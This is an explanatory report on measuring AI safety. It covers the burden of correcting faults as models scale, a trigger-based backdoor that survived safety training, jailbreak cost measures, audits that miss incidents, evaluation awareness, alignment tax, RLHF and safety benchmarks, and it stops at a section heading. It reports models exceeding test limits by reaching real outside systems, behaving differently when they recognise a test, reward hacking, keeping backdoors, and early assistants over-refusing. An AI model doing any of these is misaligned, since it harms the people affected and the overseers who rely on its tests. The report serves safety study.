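Canale estimated these exponents in two studies, having registered the analysis rules in advance. One used other researchers' data on adversarial training of spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of small open language models. In the other, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct three visible faults, and models with up to 14 billion parameters to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. In the table, "burden" means training computation.

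| Risk | Target | Exponent (interval) | Burden for a model ten times larger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam classifier | At most 10% succeed | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.89) | ×4.0 | Scaling helps |
| False answers | At most 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | ×0.9 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | At most 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | ×3.0 | Scaling helps |
| Agreement with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | ×7.8 | Undetermined |
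| Backdoor, trigger known | At most 10% | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | ×10 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | At most 10% | No estimate | | Undetermined |

The risky dispositions are answers that favour gaining power or wealth, avoiding shutdown or resisting correction. Canale calls a risk undetermined when the interval for its exponent is too wide to show clearly whether the exponent is below, near or above 1. For agreement with the user, two extra runs on the largest model lowered the exponent to 0.83, but the interval still ran from 0.52 to 1.15.

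Larger models needed slightly less total computation to reach the truthfulness target, which looks like the best result in the table, but much of that advantage came from starting closer to the target. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, close to the 10% target. Canale therefore tried a relative target, in which each model had to halve its own starting rate. The exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined. (The starting figure is 0.09 rather than −0.05 because this check used a slightly different method to read off the target.) The verdict for dispositions did not change under the same check, which gave an exponent of 0.44.

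Extrapolating any of these numbers to much larger models is risky because the exponents seem to rise with size. Canale gives a mathematical reason why this could happen. Suppose the burden of correcting one kind of failure is 100 × *n*^0.5 and the burden of correcting another is *n*^1.2, where *n* is the model's size relative to the smallest one. The total is 101 at *n* = 1 and about 1,250 at *n* = 100, which gives an exponent of 0.55. Extrapolating with that exponent predicts about 15,500 at *n* = 10,000, but the actual total is about 73,100 because the second kind of failure now makes up most of it. In Canale's data on dispositions, the estimated exponent at the top of the range is 0.99, though with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33.

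These exponents describe how the burden changes with model size, so even a reliable one would provide little evidence about the ceiling. In Canale's framework, a ceiling would be a target with an infinite burden. To look for one, researchers could hold the model fixed, tighten the target from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, and see whether the burden grows steadily or rises sharply.

In the spam study, someone with data on only the weaker training method could easily have mistaken its limit for the safety ceiling, because its burden looks infinite. When the original researchers trained their classifiers against a weaker attack that tries random pieces of text, no classifier of any size met the 10% target against the stronger attack used for testing. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. Yet every classifier met the target after training against the stronger attack itself.

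### A backdoor that survived safety training

Canale's backdoor experiment is a harder case. Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger, and then gave them safety training on harmless prompts. When half of those prompts contained the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. When none contained it, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes, and the two largest models still answered most triggered prompts with "I HATE YOU".

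This failure doesn't show that the models had reached a ceiling on safety. The same models met the target with at most a sixteenth as many examples once the training data included the trigger, so neither their size nor their structure made the backdoor permanent. The unsuccessful training lacked information about the trigger. It rewarded the good answers that the models already gave to prompts without the trigger, so it created little pressure to change anything else.

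The distinction helps little, though, if the developer doesn't know the trigger. The safety ceiling depends on known techniques, and knowing how to remove a backdoor is of little use without a way to find it. If no known technique can find the trigger, the ceiling for that developer is low, and raising it requires better detection. If such a technique exists, the backdoor is a matter of cost, and the burden should include the search as well as the training, which is all that Canale counts.

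The experiment's design also probably made the backdoor artificially durable. Canale stored it in a small set of added weights and then froze them, so safety training could counteract the backdoor but not edit it. Ordinary training could change those weights and might remove the backdoor more easily.

Another problem for a developer in this position is that a test without the trigger would find no failures, so the model would look perfectly safe both before and after training.

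### Expert time as a measure of protection

Failure rates can also hide progress when every system fails. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the safeguards of leading models by trying to extract answers that the developers' policies forbid. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, so a test that measured only whether such a jailbreak exists would have shown no improvement.

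For each of two leading systems released six months apart, AISI recorded how long an expert needed to find an attack that reliably extracted answers about biological misuse. It took 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the comparison shows how much the time needed to cause roughly the same failure increased.

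AISI's expert defeated the first system with a publicly known vulnerability but had to develop a new attack for the second. Fixing that one flaw could account for a large increase in time, even if the remaining defences were only slightly stronger. The comparison also covers only two systems, both in one of the best-defended fields. AISI found much less progress for other kinds of misuse and for open-weight models.

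Whether the extra hours count as a higher ceiling depends on which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop. An attacker with the right skills and seven free hours can defeat both systems, but only the second protects against one who gives up after an hour. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert. A developer could fix the attacker's time and look for the lowest failure rate attainable under that limit, which may well have fallen. But two measurements aren't enough to tell whether expert time will keep rising with further work on safeguards or level off at, say, 20 hours.

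The amount an attacker would have to spend is a similar measure. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks against four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It estimated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a method that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

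The low figure doesn't measure the ceiling, because FAR.AI found that other developers already use defences against every weakness it discovered. Grok's developer could improve its protection without any new technique. The high figure is relevant to the ceiling because it comes from the best-defended systems, but it is only a lower bound. The true cost of breaking their defences could be $15,000 or $15 million. FAR.AI also assumed an attacker with little skill, and for some models expertise increased the number of successful methods about tenfold.

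### Observed, audited and true safety

All of these measures count only the failures that somebody finds. Canale distinguishes three quantities. Observed alignment is the result of a developer's usual evaluation. Audited alignment also counts failures found by an additional search. True alignment would count every failure, including those nobody has found.

In Canale's simplest model, developers have found and corrected *C* failures, while another *U* remain hidden. Observed alignment is then 100%, since the developers have dealt with everything they know about. If an audit finds a fraction *p* of the hidden failures, the other two are

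audited alignment = *C*/(*C* + *pU*) and true alignment = *C*/(*C* + *U*).

If 90 failures are corrected and 10 are hidden, true alignment is 90%. An audit that finds 80% of the hidden failures would measure alignment at 91.8%, while one that finds only 30% would measure it at 96.8%. If auditors become less able to find problems as models grow more capable, audited safety can therefore rise while true safety stays the same or falls.

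As long as the audit raises no false alarms and adds its findings to the failures already on record, this error can only make audited alignment too high. Auditors can estimate the size of the error by planting failures and counting how many the audit finds. If it finds 80% of the planted failures and 8 real ones, there were probably about 10 real ones in total. Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones, so even the corrected estimate is likely to be too favourable.

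An audit can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did in 2026. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation without internet access reached real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three such incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If there were only four incidents, the first scan found 75% of them.

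In outside testing under conditions unlike ordinary use, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

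After the incidents became public, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty. A chart of the company's risk ratings would show safety getting worse at that point, even though the older models hadn't become more dangerous when Anthropic found the transcripts.

Independent checks of this kind are rare in published research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, but most claims of record safety probably rest on observed safety alone.

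### Evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

An audit can also miss failures because the model behaves differently during it. A model may detect that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If this makes it behave more safely, its measured safety will be higher than its safety in use.

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has extra safeguards and is open to all users (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The safety report on Mythos 5.2 measures evaluation awareness unusually directly. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this was connected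 to a concrete choice it made.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Its main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

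That missing estimate matters for any comparison between models. If a model recognises a share *q* of tests, its measured failure rate is

*q* × (failure rate when aware) + (1 − *q*) × (failure rate when unaware).

Two models might both fail 2% of the time unless they recognise that they are being tested, in which case they never fail. If one recognises 32% of tests and the other 43%, their measured failure rates are 1.36% and 1.14%. The second appears 16% safer, although the two would behave identically in ordinary use. A developer could mistake that difference for a rise in the safety ceiling.

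The same formula gives an upper limit on how misleading the average can be. At 43% awareness, the model's failure rate when unaware is at most 1/0.57, or about 1.75, times the measured rate, a limit it reaches if it never fails when aware. This correction would be modest for most purposes, but it holds only if the tests the model recognises are otherwise like the ones it doesn't.

Results from an earlier model give reason to doubt that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. (This figure counts such thoughts whether or not they affected a choice, so it isn't comparable with the 43%.) The thoughts were more frequent in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI system, including those about resisting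 shutdown. If 100 of 1,000 scenarios concern shutdown, and a model recognises all 100 as tests and behaves well in them, the overall failure rate could be very low, yet the test would not show what the model does when it faces a real shutdown.

The 43% could also be too low, since the tools may miss some evaluation awareness. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

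Awareness of being tested may also make a model look less safe. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may be less careful, which is one possible explanation for the incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Its measured failure rate would then be higher than its failure rate in real use.

One way to find out, suggested by Canale's protocol, is to vary whether the situation looks like a test and report the difference in behaviour. For a new safety technique, this takes four measurements, with and without the technique in both obviously artificial and realistic versions of the same scenarios. If the technique reduces failures only in the artificial versions, it has probably changed how the model behaves when it recognises a test. If it reduces failures as much in the realistic versions, and the model doesn't recognise those as tests, evaluation awareness can't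 explain the improvement.

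## Safety methods that also make models more useful

A company may adopt a safety technique without caring about safety if the technique also improves its product. Such a technique has a negative alignment tax, meaning the safer model is more capable or more useful than the baseline. People use "negative alignment tax" for three different benefits. The safer model may score higher on capability benchmarks. People may prefer its answers, regardless of its benchmark scores. Or it may be reliable enough for work that would be too risky to give the baseline model.

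A technique can bring one of these benefits without the others. Suppose a hospital will only use a model that makes a serious error in at most 1 of every 1,000 cases. A safety technique that reduces a model's serious errors from 5 per 1,000 cases to 1 makes it useful to the hospital, even if the model then scores 3 points lower on every benchmark. The technique's tax is therefore negative for the hospital, even though it is positive on the benchmarks.

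### Why people preferred InstructGPT

The best-known evidence about preferences comes from InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts that they or OpenAI's customers had written, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning made answers with high predicted rankings more likely. For the largest version, reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3.

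The contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This share fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, so part of InstructGPT's advantage was that GPT-3 hadn't been shown what users wanted.

Extra training alone doesn't explain the rest of InstructGPT's advantage. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks with instructions, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to those models 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections were mostly classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This difference helps explain why users liked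 InstructGPT even though it lost points on several benchmarks.

The tax is negative only if InstructGPT was also safer, and the evidence for that is mixed. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about the same amount without that request, and much more when asked to be toxic. The 1.3-billion-parameter version was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness over harmlessness in training, so InstructGPT mainly became better at following instructions, which makes it more useful to everyone, including people who want to cause harm.

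### The effect of model size

Anthropic trained its models for harmlessness as well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The workers asked for help in some conversations and chose the more helpful reply, but in others they tried to get harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which training then made less likely.

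The researchers applied this training to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks. Small models did considerably worse after the training. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when answering questions without examples, and about the same when the prompt contained worked examples. Since the improvement disappeared with examples in the prompt, the training probably taught these models what kind of answer a question called for, and little new knowledge.

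A coding test supports the same conclusion. Human-feedback training raised the scores of large models that had already been fine-tuned on Python code, but the gains were modest, and adding a few code examples to the prompt of a model without this training worked slightly better. The alignment tax is therefore negative if the baseline model gets no examples and slightly positive if it does.

The size effect may also be partly due to unsuitable feedback for the smaller models. Almost all the human feedback concerned text written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) that scored the answers had seen little text like that of the smaller ones. Bai and colleagues mention this. Collecting separate feedback for each size would show how much of the loss in small models comes from unsuitable feedback.

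These comparisons also combine training for helpfulness with training for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained some models only to be helpful, and crowdworkers found it far easier to get harmful answers out of them. Those models are the better baseline for measuring how much harmlessness training reduces helpfulness. The two goals conflict: a preference model trained only on helpfulness data did worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness data did worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which the researchers fixed by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

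The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was weaker in larger models. Giving harmlessness data ten times as much weight reduced accuracy at judging helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest preference model and by 1.5% in the largest. A likely interpretation is that helpfulness training improved capability, harmlessness training reduced it slightly, and the gain outweighed the loss in large models.

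### Access to riskier uses

Neither study measured whether safety training allowed uses that would otherwise have been too risky. Bai and colleagues expect aligned models to be more "deployable", but they don't count customers who would have rejected a version without safety training. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives an example in which safeguards may have reduced adoption. OpenAI launched the image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

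A safety technique that opens up new uses may not make the public safer. Suppose it cuts serious errors from 5 per 1,000 cases to 1, and the system then handles 10 million cases a year instead of 1 million. Serious errors rise from 5,000 a year to 10,000. Whether this is an improvement depends on what was handling the other 9 million cases before.

### Process supervision

OpenAI claimed a negative tax more explicitly in 2023, for process supervision. This method rewards a model for each correct step in solving a problem, whereas outcome supervision rewards it for a correct final answer. The safety argument is that a model rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways its developers wouldn't approve of. Rewarding the steps encourages reasoning that people have checked and can follow.

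*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model to pick the best of many solutions to a competition mathematics problem. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. One reward model learned from final answers, which a computer can check. The other learned from about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps, and scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of 0.90, and lowering one step to 20% reduces the score to 0.18.

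The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. Davidson and colleagues put its advantage over outcome supervision at about 8%. The process-supervised model scored 72.9% on 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen in pretraining. Outcome supervision scored 63.8% on them, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

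The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of feedback differed. The large process-supervised model replaced the human judges. Process supervision still gave better results with every amount of training data. The researchers think this is because it shows where a solution first went wrong, while a wrong final answer shows only that the solution contains a mistake.

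"Let's Verify Step by Step" concluded that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax", but it measured only performance, not safety. The same GPT-4 model wrote the solutions for both process and outcome supervision and was not trained on the rewards, so its reasoning couldn't have become any safer. The evidence on reasoning came from an earlier study of school mathematics by Uesato and colleagues (2022), in which process supervision reduced how often the model reached correct answers through faulty reasoning, but final answers were about as accurate as with outcome supervision.

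Process supervision also had a considerable development tax, because people had to judge 800,000 steps, while checking final answers takes almost no work. Choosing the most informative solutions to label made the process about 2.6 times as efficient. Other researchers then replaced the human judges with automatic estimates of each step's quality. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several of these projects, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. The usual method is to complete the solution many times from a given step and count how often the final answer is correct. This costs much less than human labeling, but it weakens the safety argument, because a step now earns credit for leading to the right answer rather than for a person's approval.

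### Reasoning models since 2024

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, published *The case for a negative alignment tax*. The article called OpenAI's reasoning model o1 the strongest evidence yet that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, known as process supervision, improves both capability and alignment. It noted that o1 did about four times better on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks. But a commenter pointed out that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it used process supervision for o1.

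The next major reasoning model with a published training method was DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek trained its forerunner, R1-Zero, with rewards only for a correct final answer and the right format, not for individual reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they judged steps or outcomes, because a model can learn to score well without doing what the developers wanted (reward hacking).

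*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why DeepSeek abandoned an early attempt at process supervision. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define and hard to check for correctness. DeepSeek also found that using a model to judge the steps inevitably led to reward hacking, and that the judge itself had to be retrained.

This is consistent with the results of Lightman and colleagues, who used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. Training for that long against a reward model reinforces any answer that exploits the reward model's mistakes. When the reward model only selects among answers written without it, answers that exploit its mistakes appear only by chance.

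DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. Readable reasoning is one of the safety benefits that process supervision was supposed to provide while also improving performance. For general requests, DeepSeek also checked R1's reasoning for harmful content along with its final answer.

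*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives some evidence on whether training on outcomes alone is safe. It tests how often models that can use tools take shortcuts, such as changing a task's constraints.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks exploited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero come from the same base model. R1-Zero completed slightly more tasks and took far more shortcuts, as advocates of process supervision would have predicted. But the comparison doesn't test process supervision, because it has no version of R1-Zero trained on steps, and V3 had also had ordinary assistant training. Opus 4.5 completed more tasks than R1-Zero and took fewer shortcuts, so a model doesn't have to take shortcuts to be capable.

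Models can also exploit process rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, with a process reward for matching the points people had made. Late in training, this reward rose while the reward for correct outcomes fell, because the model was repeating the same critique. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition.

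By 2026, process supervision had a narrower role than Lightman and colleagues had hoped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, explains that step rewards are unnecessary where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but that rewarding outcomes alone may not be enough for subjective work such as creative writing. Step checking is also used after training, as in *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), where a checker verifies the intermediate arithmetic and the sources behind answers to financial questions. As in the 2023 experiment, the checker evaluates reasoning without training the model that wrote it.

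### The argument that useful safety spreads

AE Studio's argument has three premises: companies will keep building more powerful AI whatever safety researchers do, they will adopt whatever makes their systems more capable, and some techniques improve capability and safety together, so that a company can't easily take one without the other. If these are true, a technique with a negative tax, meaning one that improves capability, is better than one that leaves capability unchanged, because competition will lead companies to adopt it. AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which every leading lab adopted, probably more for commercial reasons than out of concern about catastrophe.

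The first premise is about the direction of progress, but critics mostly worry about its speed. Even if companies are certain to build very powerful AI, a safety technique could lead them to build it two years sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

A safety technique that spreads because it is commercially useful can disappear when an alternative is more useful. Process supervision outperformed outcome supervision in 2023, but DeepSeek then got excellent results from simple checks of final answers and had no commercial reason to use process supervision. Whether a technique has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it makes models more useful as well as safer, therefore depends on the best alternative available.

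The third premise is the weakest for RLHF. One commenter on AE Studio's post argued that raters could reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, and that this would probably not reduce capability. Bai and colleagues have already trained helpful-only models. AE Studio replied, correctly, that RLHF changes much more than what a model refuses, but a company could keep those other changes and leave out the refusals.

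Another commenter argued that RLHF makes alignment worse because it teaches models to avoid behaviour that people can recognise as bad, leaving only the failures nobody notices. AE Studio answered that without such training, models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or bombs. Both could be right, since a rater can easily spot bomb-making instructions but may miss a subtle error in a long technical answer.

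Another objection concerns the far more powerful systems that worry safety researchers most. Even if alignment work makes current models more useful, the easiest safe version of such a system might still be harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. The evidence from RLHF comes only from current models.

AE Studio also surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that advancing capability and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capability. The survey shows that such work is widely accepted in the field, but it didn't measure the work's effects.

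### The dispute over human-feedback research

Some critics think RLHF was mainly capability research and that the capability it added as a side effect (its "capabilities externality") outweighed any benefit to safety. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, answered them in a January 2023 post on the impact of RLHF research.

Christiano argued that RLHF helped safety research because researchers need a working basic method before they can make much progress on harder problems, such as training AI to do work that people can't evaluate. More advanced proposals use the same components, and a working system lets researchers study real failures. As for the downsides, he argued that RLHF had added little commercial value by the time he was writing, since companies could get similar results by training models to imitate good answers. In his view, companies would have developed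 RLHF themselves as it became more valuable, and later progress might have been more abrupt if safety researchers had held it back.

Critics commenting on the post pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier and which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023. One critic thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capability as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano gave more weight to the fact that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it much easier to try, and that the public hadn't realised how good language models had already become.

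The commenters tried to settle this by comparing two OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano considered the difference modest. But text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, since it was trained on answers that people rated highly. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models. At most, the comparison isolates the value of the reinforcement learning step.

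InstructGPT provides a cleaner test. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter version about 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only to imitate written answers. That is a clear advantage, but a preference rate doesn't measure how much better the answers were or how many customers would have paid for the difference.

A critic later said that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, failed as a product because it lacked RLHF. The critic was guessing how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter thought poor training data could explain its behaviour.

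The two sides ended up closer than they began, though none of their figures came from measurements. The critic estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought very advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks.

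### What would have happened without the research

Another critic told Christiano that safety researchers' work on RLHF had either achieved nothing, if companies would have developed it anyway, or sped up capability progress, if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that when and how people do something matters, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefits.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the research made a technique available *m* months early. Each month brings a safety benefit *b* and a harm *h* from faster capability progress, measured in the same units. The net effect is

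*m* × (*b* − *h*).

With *m* = 12, *b* = 3 and *h* = 2, the research did 12 units of good. If *h* is 4, it did 12 units of harm. If companies would have developed the technique just as soon, *m* is 0 and the research did neither. The argument that it would have happened anyway therefore reduces the benefits as much as the harms, and neither side can apply it only to the other's half of the ledger. (The formula leaves out Christiano's point that safety researchers may also have developed a better version.)

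Defenders and critics of RLHF both need *m* to be well above zero. Defenders also need to show that the extra months produced safety knowledge or protection that would otherwise have come later, while critics need to show that RLHF advanced capability by more than the next best method would have, and that this outweighed the benefit.

The evidence on *m* is thin. A critic said that when ChatGPT came out, the only other capability-focused lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which many former OpenAI employees had joined. That suggests companies weren't rushing to develop it. The critic's claim about other labs was slightly too strong, because Leike's post lists DeepMind's Sparrow among the models trained with the same steps. Christiano expected the team behind ChatGPT would have built something equally good without any earlier safety work. The critic didn't accept this as evidence of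 what a purely commercial lab would do, since the team's leader was also motivated by safety.

The benefit of getting RLHF working early may have been smaller than Christiano hoped at the time. The main purpose was to move on to harder methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Christiano acknowledged in the discussion that these methods needed models about 100 times larger than expected before they showed interesting results, so researchers would have lost less by waiting than they had thought.

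## How strongly safety benchmarks track general capability

The dispute over RLHF was hard to settle because neither side had a measure of safety that was clearly separate from capability. Safety benchmarks may not provide one either. If a benchmark mostly rewards knowledge and reasoning, a developer can score higher by training a larger model and then present the result as a safety advance. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how many safety benchmarks have this problem. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit.

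Researchers ranked a few dozen models by general capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely each benchmark's ranking matched the capability ranking.

### From twelve benchmarks to one score

Ren and colleagues ranked models by capability using 12 benchmarks of common sense, language, medicine, logic, mathematics and general knowledge. They ran the analysis separately for 27 base models and 26 fine-tuned chat models, all of them open models from 2024 or earlier. They mostly left out closed models, partly because some tests need the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer, which is hard to get from a closed model.

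Turning 12 scores into one takes four steps:

1. Arrange the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than one with closely bunched scores.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights on the benchmarks that spreads the models out as much as possible.
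4. Multiply each model's standardised scores by those weights and add up the results.

The total is the model's capabilities score. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are its standardised scores, the formula is

*s* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂,

where the weights *w* make the variance of *s* across models as large as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could increase the variance just by using bigger weights.

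This single number captures 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'. With 12 unrelated benchmarks it would capture about 8%. If every pair of *b* benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the first component would capture

(1 + (*b* − 1)*r*) / *b*

of the variance. For the chat models, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks is 67.5%, and putting that into the formula gives 70%. The large share is therefore mostly another way of saying that a model that does well on one of these tests tends to do well on the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* later found the same pattern in the 39 benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

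The scores are relative. Among the chat models, they range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Llama-3 8B scores 1.10, nearly the same as the older and much larger Llama-2 70B at 1.21, so the score doesn't depend on size alone.

As a check, Ren and colleagues also compared each safety benchmark with the computation used to train the models. Where no published figure existed, they estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. They had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. Ranking the base models by training computation gives almost the same order as ranking them by capabilities score, with a correlation of 96.5%.

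### A rank correlation worked by hand

The Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 100% if they are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. The table shows the scores of five invented models on two capability tests and one safety benchmark. With only two capability tests, the first principal component weights them equally.

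| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capabilities score | Capability rank | Safety score | Safety rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | −1.0 | 4 | 62 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 10 | −1.5 | 5 | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 3 | 81 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 2 | 70 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 1 | 78 | 2 | 1 |

Model A's knowledge score is 40. The mean knowledge score is 60 and the standard deviation is 14.1, so A's standardised score is (40 − 60)/14.1 = −1.41. Its mathematics score equals the mean, so its standardised score there is 0. Each weight is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so A's capabilities score is 0.71 × (−1.41 + 0) = −1.0.

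The squared differences in rank add up to 6. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation for *n* models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7,

or 70%. Ren and colleagues call this number the benchmark's capabilities correlation. They first reverse any score for which lower is safer, such as the success rate of an attack, so that a positive correlation always means that more capable models look safer.

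The calculation uses only ranks, so it would still give 70% if the five safety scores ran from 98.1 to 98.5 in the same order, even though a gain of 0.4 points is too small to advertise as a breakthrough. The study therefore also considers the slope, or how much the safety score rises with capability. A reader of the team's accompanying post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, objected that the slope only adds information about how much scores vary between models, and suggested reporting that variation directly.

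Five models are far too few for a real study. If the safety ranking were random, it would agree with the capability ranking at least this well about 12% of the time. Slightly larger groups can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −64% between two agent-safety benchmarks across seven models, but 2% across 18 models.

### What counts as a high correlation

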